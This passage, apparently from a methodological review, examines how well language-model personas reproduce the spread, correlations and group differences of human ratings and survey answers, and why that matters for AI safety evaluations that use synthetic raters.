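Suppose people rate how offensive a reply is on a scale from 1 to 5, and a developer treats any rating above 4 as a serious objection. The ratings follow a normal curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. (This is an approximation, since real ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5.) The threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so 10.6% of raters are above it. If synthetic raters have the correct mean but half the standard deviation, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.6% of them are above it. A developer relying on the synthetic ratings would expect about one user in 160 to object seriously, when about one in ten would.

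A halved standard deviation is realistic for users who share a profile. The figures from Suchecki and Florès imply that the standard deviation within profiles was 56% of the human level for Gemini and 43% for GPT-5-mini. The loss was smaller across all profiles combined. The total variance in the table would put the share above 4 at 9.0% for Gemini and 5.5% for GPT-5-mini. If the mean lies above the threshold, compression instead overstates the share who object, so a divided public looks closer to unanimous whichever side is larger.

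Compression also makes results look more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the mean of 100 ratings extends 1.96 × 1.2/√100 ≈ 0.24 points either side for people, and 0.12 points for the synthetic raters. Neither interval accounts for bias. Suchecki and Florès found that the models' mean answers differed from people's by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations on average. Half a standard deviation is 0.6 points here, five times the synthetic margin of error. Collecting more synthetic ratings would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

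The same false precision affects comparisons. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 ratings and their means differ by 0.2 points. That difference is 1.2 standard errors with human ratings, which could easily be chance, but 2.4 with the compressed ratings, which the developer would call statistically significant.

The reply would also look less controversial than it is. About 60% of the human ratings lie within one point of the mean, compared with 90% of the synthetic ones. A developer who sends only disputed replies to human reviewers might never send this one. Low variance helps when only the mean matters, because it makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how many people object.

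### Opinions that move together

Checks on single questions cannot show whether a synthetic population combines opinions as people do. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. They started from the correlations between all pairs of the 15 questions. The eigenvalues of that correlation matrix, λ₁ to λ₁₅, give the amount of variance along 15 uncorrelated directions, and the ratio is

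(λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

If the answers are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 225/15 = 15. If one underlying attitude determines every answer, one eigenvalue is 15, the others are 0, and the ratio is 1. For two questions with correlation r, the ratio is 2/(1 + r²). In the ten-person example at the start, the correlation was 0.2 for the people and 1.0 for the role-playing model, so the people's answers had 1.92 dimensions and the model's had one.

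The ratio was 9.67 among the 12,442 people with complete answers, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios imply a typical (root mean square) correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The models received each question in a separate request, and only the profile linked one answer to the next. They could not see their earlier answers, so an effort to stay consistent with those answers can't explain the higher correlations.

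Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same tightness in 28 models when they compared the models' answers on 52 attitudes with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They measured how much of the variation a single combination of the answers could capture, and how strongly the answers depended on one another overall. Both measures were substantially higher for the models, which exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and missed some of the smaller ones. Controlling for the traits in the persona prompt also weakened the links between attitudes far more in the models than in people, which fits the finding that the profile drives too many answers at once.

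Answers from newer models still vary too little. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested two open models and GPT-6.1-Sol on American political surveys. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, had the highest figure on both measures, and the standard deviation of its answers within each party was only 41% of the human level. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one request, which may have made the answers more consistent.

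Too few dimensions also mean that some kinds of people are missing. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares whole sets of answers by measuring how far each real respondent is from the most similar synthetic one. None of the models tested covered the range of real respondents in either of two surveys. Under the main settings, all of them did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. In a safety evaluation, the missing people might include someone who is relaxed about swearing but strict about medical advice.

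### Post-training as a cause

Most chatbots begin as base models, which learn to continue text written by people. Post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that score well with people or on automatic checks. Rewarding the best answer could plausibly teach a model to give that answer every time, even when people's answers would vary.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, started with tasks that involve no opinions. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect its output, but it always gave the more probable answer instead of varying its answers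 in the requested proportions.

To test whether post-training was responsible for the narrow spread, one study compared three base models with their post-trained versions. It measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make two distributions match. Average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in one model family, from 0.20 to 0.45 in another and from 0.20 to 0.54 in the third. OLMo-2's developers published each stage of its training, so the study could also track error by stage. Error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. By contrast, extra training on ordinary text and code did not increase error in a Qwen model. The matched comparisons used only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The base models were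 also poor at the harder tasks, so post-training seems to worsen an existing weakness.

GPT-4o's answers to real survey questions also varied little. Jang and colleagues tested 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57% of them the answer never changed. A single real person would mostly repeat an answer too, so this is an error only when the persona represents everyone who fits the profile.

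The model still contained information about how opinions differ. When Jang and colleagues combined the answers of 100 personas, the distribution was 0.46 away from the real survey result, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model what percentage of people would choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports a similar division in its comparison of three base models with their post-trained versions on an American survey about economics. The base models were consistently better at imitating individual respondents, while the post-trained versions were generally better at estimating the distribution directly.

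Even direct estimates get worse when people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on SIMBENCH, which covers 20 datasets. They sorted the questions by entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly among the options. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points out of 100 where people agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of 24% to 76%, so a reply that 40% of people find offensive is well into the range where post-training lowered scores.

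Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something people really write, so it has to leave some probability for minority views. Reward training lets a model give them little weight if another answer gets a higher reward. In their statistical breakdown, post-training gained 6.5 points, probably from better instruction-following, and lost 1.7 points from narrower answers. The comparison is imperfect because they read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages.

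None of the 45 models tested did well in absolute terms. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning it closed about 40% of the gap between an even split across the options and the human distribution. Many scored below 20. Some of the worst results came from questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny people find jokes, where even the best models often did worse than an even split. The results on jokes are a concern for offence ratings because the two tasks are similar. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

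### Averaging and overused cues

A model might also lose variance because it gives the average answer for a profile instead of the answer of one person who fits it. If the average 50-year-old teacher is mildly worried about climate change, every synthetic 50-year-old teacher will be mildly worried.

Suchecki and Florès tested this by estimating the average human answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated with those averages at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for individual people's answers. After they removed each model's overall bias on each question, the models' answers were also closer to the averages than people's answers were. Without that correction, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the averages than people's were, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer.

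Averaging can account for the missing variance within profiles, but not for the excess variance between them. A model that always gave the exact human average for each profile would have a total variance of about 0.19, the variance of those averages. Gemini's profile-driven variance was 0.617, so it was exaggerating the differences between profiles, like a judge who puts too much weight on a few clues.

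The clues closest in meaning to the question influenced the models' answers most. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the variation the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. Country mattered most for people on that question. Across all the questions, country accounted for 32% of the predictable variation among people and only 9% in GPT-5-mini. Human proxies similarly rely on what they know about a person. Part of the models' greater reliance on values could be an artefact of the prompt, because Suchecki and Florès always listed the values last, just before the question.

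To test what happens without the strongest clues, they took 1,000 profiles and hid the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, either by deleting them or by marking them "not recorded". Over half of the answers changed, compared with about 30% when they repeated the same prompt. The variance explained by the profile fell from 0.43 to 0.23 when they deleted the attributes and to 0.22 when they marked them "not recorded", so the shorter prompt was not the main reason for the drop. In an earlier run that hid only the strongest attribute, the next strongest took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

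Removing attributes from descriptions of real people moves the variance in their opinions from between profiles to within them and leaves the total unchanged. If GPT-5-mini had been imitating people drawn at random from those who fitted each description, its total variance would have stayed at 0.61 and the within-profile part would have roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. Instead, the total fell to 0.43 and the within-profile part barely changed, at 0.20. With less information, the model gave its most common answer more often. An evaluator who has only each rater's age and gender should therefore not expect the model to make up for the missing details with more varied answers.

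Post-training and the overuse of clues are compatible explanations. Post-training could make a model settle on one answer per profile, while the clues determine which answer that is. Suchecki and Florès tested only post-trained models, so their data can't separate their effects.

### Adding randomness

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its less probable answers more often, is a poor remedy for low variance when one answer dominates. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the model's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. Turning those odds into a 70% to 30% split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. On survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the error by only 0.015.

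Asking the same question again adds little spread. Suchecki and Florès put all 15 questions to 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's personas three times, at the model's default temperature of 1. Two answers from the same persona to the same question matched 70.5% of the time. The differences between repeats had a variance of 0.098, about 12% of the variance among people that their profiles don't explain.

Adding more random variation to the personas' ratings would not reproduce how real raters differ. A real person who dislikes one racist joke will probably dislike the next, whereas a persona that answers at random may object to a reply today and accept it tomorrow. This distinction doesn't matter for a single reply if 40% object either way, but it does when an evaluator looks at several replies.

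Bang and colleagues measured reliability by comparing repeated answers from the same persona with those of people surveyed twice, ten days apart. They tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and invented life stories, each combined with adjustments that matched the answers to known totals for each party. On Qwen3.8-27B, these methods brought the excess correlations between issues closer to realistic levels, but the personas were only 33% to 59% as reliable as people. The personas switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for people. When they forced the personas to answer consistently, the excess correlations returned.

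Rewording the prompt produces more useful variation than changing the temperature. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description between requests. This cut the error of the combined answers from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap more closely. The error was still well above the 0.22 they got by asking for percentages. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect.

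### Adding detail about the person

If 31 attributes are too few to make a synthetic respondent an individual, hundreds might be enough. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", each a model prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other topics. Of the people invited back for 19 new studies, 1,784 took part, and the twins answered the same study questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

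The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the model's answers without any record than to the real people's answers. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.25 from the real person's, by 0.18 from that of a model given no information about the person, and by 0.13 from that of a model given only 14 demographic facts.

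| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers. This measure is lenient because an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's, and even random answers score 0.629. Twins can therefore reach 75% accuracy while adding almost nothing to a demographic description. The correlation shows that the longer record helped the model tell people apart, but at 0.20 it accounts for only 4% of the variance in people's answers.

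Peng and colleagues got these results with GPT-4.1, then tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, different temperatures, and a shorter summary of each person's record. The best version, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, reached a correlation of 0.23. Another kind of record might work better. Earlier researchers built twins from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across one person's answers to many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by giving popular answers. An evaluator who wants to know which users will object needs the correlation across people, which Peng and colleagues report.

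### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of human answers, can correct the spread on individual questions without correcting how a respondent's answers relate to each other. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned two open models on parts of two large surveys and tested them on new questions, new countries or both. Models trained on one question at a time matched the distribution of answers well. But they drew each answer separately, so only the respondent's background connected the answers, and the questionnaires had the wrong internal consistency. For one of the models, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency, differed from the human value by an average of 0.36 on new questions about personal values.

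Their solution uses two fine-tuned models. One learns how often people choose each option. The other learns from complete questionnaires which answers tend to come from the same person, and it generates whole synthetic respondents. A final step reweights these respondents until the share choosing each option matches the first model's estimates. This reduced the average error in alpha from 0.36 to 0.08 without making the distributions for single questions worse. With 1,000 people in the training set instead of the full 28,268, the error was 0.07, compared with 0.41 for training on single questions. To use this method, an evaluator would need many items rated by the same people, as in DICES-350.

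Training on general human behaviour is less effective. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues found that it preserved more of the disagreement between people than ordinary post-training did, but it scored only 8.5 on SIMBENCH, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

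### Giving personas lasting differences

Bang and colleagues tried to add the missing variance directly. They gave each persona traits that the survey had not recorded: a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and positions on particular issues that departed from the party line. A Democrat might be "noticeably more conservative" than similar people on climate policy and more liberal on banking. They drew these traits at random and made departures more common among personas with little interest in politics, because studies of real voters show that pattern. They then made each persona's answers more consistent and adjusted the totals to match human results for each party.

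The traits stay with the persona, so they create differences between people with the same profile without making anyone's answers unstable. On Qwen, the personas were 95% as reliable as people, and their answers on unrelated issues were only 1.1 times as strongly correlated as people's. Bang and colleagues compared methods by the total error in the correlations between questions, after bringing every method to 90% of human reliability where they could. On the first survey, the error was 1.65 for their personas and 2.15 for the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model. Adding irrelevant details of the same length, such as hobbies and daily routines, did not produce the improvement.

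The added traits were less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol. After the adjustment for party totals, they gave a higher error than an instruction to be diverse (2.22 compared with 1.91). The model applied each departure from the party line equally to every question on that issue, which made those answers too similar. The researchers also couldn't adjust the consistency of its answers, because they didn't have access to its probabilities.

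Randomly assigned traits can make a synthetic population more realistic, but they can't make a persona resemble a particular person, so they don't help a personalised filter. The researchers also set the level of disagreement themselves, choosing how often Democrats depart from their party on climate policy and checking the result against real surveys. Bang and colleagues tested the method only on American political surveys, where party is the main division. To use it for offensiveness ratings, a developer would need human ratings to work out which unrecorded traits make people with the same profile disagree about a reply, and how common those traits are.

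## How errors differ between groups of raters

A synthetic rater can match the average and spread of a whole population's ratings and still misjudge groups within it. A model prompted without a persona may match some groups' ratings better than others'. Adding a persona may move the model's ratings further from those of the group it names. The model may also give a single answer for a group whose members disagree.

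These errors affect which problems an evaluation finds. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters came from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. The paper also ran simulations that drew five raters at a time. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged, as a group, between 24 and 28 that everyone else passed as safe. An evaluator whose synthetic rater missed those groups' judgments would probably pass the images too.

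### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with groups of human raters. The raters had scored the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets on a five-point scale, and had reported their gender, age, race and education. For each of 7,210 texts, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five scores, first without a persona and then with personas that named one or two characteristics, such as "Black" or "Black woman".

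To compare a model's probabilities with a group's ratings, they used the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, this is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work means the amount moved times the number of steps. Moving everybody from 1 to 2 costs 1, and moving everybody from 1 to 5 costs 4. For distributions p and q, the formula is

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

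Here P₁ is the share of p at answer 1, P₂ is the share at answers 1 and 2 together, and so on. The match score is s = 1 − EMD/4. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when everyone in one distribution answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 5.

One of their examples is a Reddit comment that swears and complains about old men telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and Llama 70B predicted their ratings.

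| | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Model, no persona | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.47 |
| Model, man persona | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Model, woman persona | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.20 |

The men and women have the same mean, so a test that compared only means would find no difference between them. But the men all chose 2 or 3, while the women's answers spanned the whole scale. Without a persona, the model's distance from the men is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, which gives a score of 0.76. Its distance from the women is 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, which gives a score of 0.64.

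The change score, Δs, measures the effect of a persona. It is the score with the persona minus the score without it, so a positive value means that the persona brought the model closer to the group. The man persona scores 0.91 against the men, a gain of 0.15. The woman persona scores 0.67 against the women, a gain of only 0.03. It puts 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which two of the four women chose, and almost none on "very offensive", which one chose. Its mean is 1.30 points below the women's, whereas without the persona the mean was 0.97 points above. The change score can therefore be slightly positive even when the persona's mean is further from the group's and the persona gives almost no probability to an answer that a minority of the group chose.

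### Whom models match without a persona

On average across the three tasks, the models without personas came closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree. They matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between the scores for White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Because the score divides the distance by 4, a gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving 36% of the ratings by one step, and a gap of 0.047 to moving 19%.

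Those sizes are unreliable because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. Suppose two groups hold the same views about a comment, with half of each choosing 2 and half choosing 4, and a model predicts this split perfectly. It scores 1 against a large sample from the first group but 0.75 against a single rater from the second, because one person can't choose both answers. The model then appears to favour the first group, although the groups don't differ. A model that puts all its probability on 2 avoids this problem, since it scores 0.75 against the large sample and, on average, 0.75 against a single rater. The number of raters therefore matters most for models with spread-out predictions, and base models' predictions were much more spread out than those of instruction-tuned models.

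Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps shrank too, but every model still matched White raters better. The direction of the racial gap therefore seems real for these models, though its size is uncertain.

The default also varies by task. All 12 instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine did on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 were also closest to people with a high school education or less. "White and college-educated" therefore describes the average of the three tasks better than it describes offensiveness, the task most similar to safety rating.

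Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, conclude that differences in error between demographic groups are not a substantial concern. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets without giving the models personas, then used regression to predict whether a model would agree with each human annotator. Disagreement among the annotators about a text predicted agreement with the model far better than gender, race or education did. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one demographic group over another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The favoured group also varied, with models agreeing more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness but more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

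The strong effect of human disagreement is partly arithmetic. If people split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", either label will match only half of them. This explains which texts produce disagreement with a model, but not whether the model disagrees with the same people each time. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White annotators into one group, so differences between Black and Asian annotators, for example, could cancel out. Their finding that the favoured group changes between datasets is harder to dismiss, and it counts against a single bias shared by all models on every task.

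The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and both found that models agreed more with White raters. They also found that models agreed less with college-educated raters about offensiveness but more with them about politeness, although some of the politeness differences that Brown and colleagues found were not significant. Different models produced this pattern, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model, but it could be specific to the few hundred people whose ratings both studies used.

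*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that in content moderation, small models from Meta and Alibaba were closer to some demographic groups than to others, but in one dataset the closest groups changed from model to model. So an evaluator can't use studies of other models and tasks to work out which group a judge is closest to.

### What happens when a persona names the group

Adding a persona made little difference to the instruction-tuned models on average. It improved the match with human raters for five models, worsened it for five and left two unchanged. But the effect differed by group. Personas brought the models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and further from Black raters, Asian raters, women, and people with a graduate degree.

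The largest of these losses was for Black raters, with a change score of −0.033. The loss was concentrated in offensiveness ratings, where the change was −0.074 for Black raters, about −0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and −0.087 for Black women. On politeness, no minority persona made the match worse. Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, but across all 23 models, size was unrelated to how much a persona helped (correlation of 0.016).

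Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes. Black raters scored comments 0.21 points more offensive than the average rater did on the five-point scale, but the instruction-tuned models exaggerated this difference, rating comments 0.32 points higher when given the Black persona. The woman persona raised the models' ratings by 0.16 points, although women's ratings were only 0.01 points above average.

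Exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the match with Black raters got worse. If the models had started at the average human rating, the Black persona would have moved them closer to Black raters, from 0.21 points below to 0.11 above. Their ratings must mostly have started too high, so any increase moved them further from the human ratings. A persona that reproduced a group's real difference exactly could worsen the match in the same way.

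The reverse happened with politeness. Without personas, the models' ratings of emails averaged about 2.5, compared with 3.3 for people's. Most personas raised the ratings and so improved the match, but only five of the 11 personas the researchers examined moved them in the direction the group actually differed from the average. The change score therefore reflects both the error in the model's general rating level and its knowledge of the group.

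Comparing personas with each other cancels out any shift they all share, leaving only the differences between them. The table makes this comparison using the group averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
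| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The personas clearly contain some information about the groups. The instruction-tuned models came close to two of the five differences, but they exaggerated the racial difference in offensiveness by half and got the Black–White difference in politeness backwards. An evaluator could learn which of these cases applied only from ratings by the groups themselves, not from the models' answers.

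Base models did better in one respect, because personas improved their match with every group. Eleven of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions of the same family and size, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effects. The base models' racial difference in offensiveness ratings is almost exactly right, which supports this. But the base models had rated comments as too offensive, and nearly every persona lowered their ratings, whichever group it named, so part of their gain came from correcting their overall level. They also started from a worse position, scoring 0.077 below the instruction-tuned models before any persona was added.

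The finding that personas help majority groups is also fragile. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the rater states their own race or gender, personas made the instruction-tuned models worse for all 16 groups. Personas made the models worse for Black raters with both wordings, but better for White raters only with the original wording.

### Studies in which personas look better

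Rastogi and colleagues found a large improvement from personas, though in a small model with 4 billion parameters. They asked it to rate the DIVE images and compared its ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that the model and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Tau was 0.024 without demographic information in the prompt and 0.23 with it. Ignoring ties, this means the model and the raters agreed on the order of about 51% of pairs without a persona and 62% with one.

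The improvement was similar for all five ethnic groups, whose tau values with personas ranged from 0.217 for Black raters to 0.247 for Latinx raters. Almost any description of a person helped, perhaps by focusing the model on the task rather than by drawing on information about how the groups differ. Scoring each persona against every group would distinguish between these explanations. If a Black persona predicted Black and White raters equally well, the word "Black" would not have made the predictions more accurate for Black raters in particular.

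In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested personas on five datasets, including DICES-350. They found no general gap in accuracy between dominant and minority groups, though there were exceptions, such as people without a high school diploma who rated politeness.

This result doesn't contradict the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues measured how far each synthetic rating was from the real one, which doesn't show whether the persona improved the rating. Groups can also have similar errors because the model predicts all of them badly. A baseline that gave every text the dataset's average rating beat all four models on politeness, where its average error was 0.85 points and the best model's was 0.93. It also beat them on doctor-patient conversations (0.87 compared with 0.99).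 On offensiveness, the best model did only slightly better than the baseline (0.78 compared with 0.82). The study is good evidence against the idea that personas always fail minority groups most, but weak evidence that they represent any group well.

### Personas that sound like outsiders

A model may learn about a group mainly from people who don't belong to it. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so when a text mentions a blind or non-binary person, someone outside the group may well have written it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses the term misportrayal for the result, which is that a persona's answers resemble outsiders' idea of a group more than the group's own answers.

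The researchers tested whether models answer more like a group's members or like outsiders, using 3,200 American participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For a question about what life is like as a member of the group, the researchers applied six measures of similarity to each model's answers, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. White people seldom mention being White, so explicit mentions probably come more often from others, which may explain the last figure.

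For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person might expect blindness to shape someone's opinion of immigration this way, but a blind person would more likely discuss border policy itself.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal when people and models rated how toxic or offensive a text was, because identity made little difference to the ratings of either. Their evidence of misportrayal therefore applies most directly to interviews and open feedback. Occhipinti and colleagues show that personas can also distort ratings, but do not show that outsiders' writing is the cause. In open answers, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre reduced misportrayal, often bringing the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women,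 perhaps because authors' names appear next to their writing far more often than their race does.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

In opinion polling, a model can stereotype respondents with little effect on its overall estimate. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models play the respondents to a 2021 American survey that asked 17,673 people whether they supported 30 policies. The table gives each model's median error across those questions, in percentage points.

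| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash has a lower overall error than GPT-5 mini, but its errors for Democrats and Republicans are nearly twice as large. An evaluator who compared only overall error would choose the model that is less accurate for both parties.

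GPT-3.5's mean error was 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans, or 20.6 points on average when weighted by group size. The error for the whole population would also have been 20.6 points if the errors for all three groups had gone in the same direction on every question. It was 10.3 points, so half of the error cancelled out when the groups were combined.

Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party and used other characteristics much less accurately. Real Republicans and Democrats depart from their party's position more often than the models predicted. When the researchers placed people and synthetic respondents on the same left–right scale, 22 of 27 models put the parties more than twice as far apart as they really were. Bang and colleagues found the same over-determination by a single characteristic in the newer GPT-6.1-Sol.

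A safety evaluation could go wrong in the same way. In the ten-person example, the role-playing model matched the overall share of people who objected but was 20 percentage points off for each group.

People with unusual combinations of characteristics are at particular risk of being stereotyped. Shor and colleagues say that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their results for GPT-3.5 are more mixed. The model's mean error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans, slightly lower than the 29.0 points for White Republicans. However, it was much worse at identifying the majority's position, which is all some evaluators need. It did so on only half of the 30 questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans.

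### Differences within a group

When a model answers as a persona, its answers can also leave out disagreement among the people the persona represents. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. They attribute it to training models to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. Post-training is a more likely cause, given the comparisons of base and post-trained models in the previous section. In their tests, raising the temperature made the answers more varied but did not eliminate flattening.

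DIVE shows that a single persona for Black raters would miss differences between age groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The value was 1.12 for Black raters overall, but 1.39 for those in Generation Z, 1.30 for millennials and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. A "Black" persona therefore has to stand for both younger people with a distinctive shared view and older people without one.

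Adding age to the persona doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding more characteristics can lower a model's agreement with people. It also points out that a characteristic may predict ratings well while the subgroups within it shift ratings in opposite directions, which no single persona can represent. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, the persona for Black women lost more than the one for Black raters in general. Amin and colleagues suggest that persona studies have mixed results because simulating individuals requires a model to capture the full range of opinion within a group, which is harder than estimating the group's average.

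Some evaluations treat the absence of group differences as a success. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* reports a "demographic sensitivity" of only about 0.12 for its model raters, meaning that their safety scores changed little with the profile in the prompt, and describes this as robustness. But the study collected no new human ratings to show how much the scores should have changed. Black raters judged the lynching-tree conversation unsafe about twice as often as White raters did, so a model that gave the same estimate for both groups would be stable but wrong about at least one.

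### How many raters a comparison needs

Small groups often provide too little data to show whether a synthetic rater is wrong. The share of Black raters who judged the lynching-tree reply unsafe, 70%, comes from only 23 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 88%, so a synthetic estimate of 55% would be consistent with the data. To estimate such a share to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 320 Black raters.

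Most datasets have far fewer raters. The offensiveness ratings that Brown and colleagues used came from 262 people, of whom 65 were not White. DIVE has many more raters and balanced groups, but each person rated only about 50 images, so a typical image has roughly one rating from each of the 30 groups. A low correlation between a model and those ratings partly reflects how much individuals vary, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model has misjudged the group.

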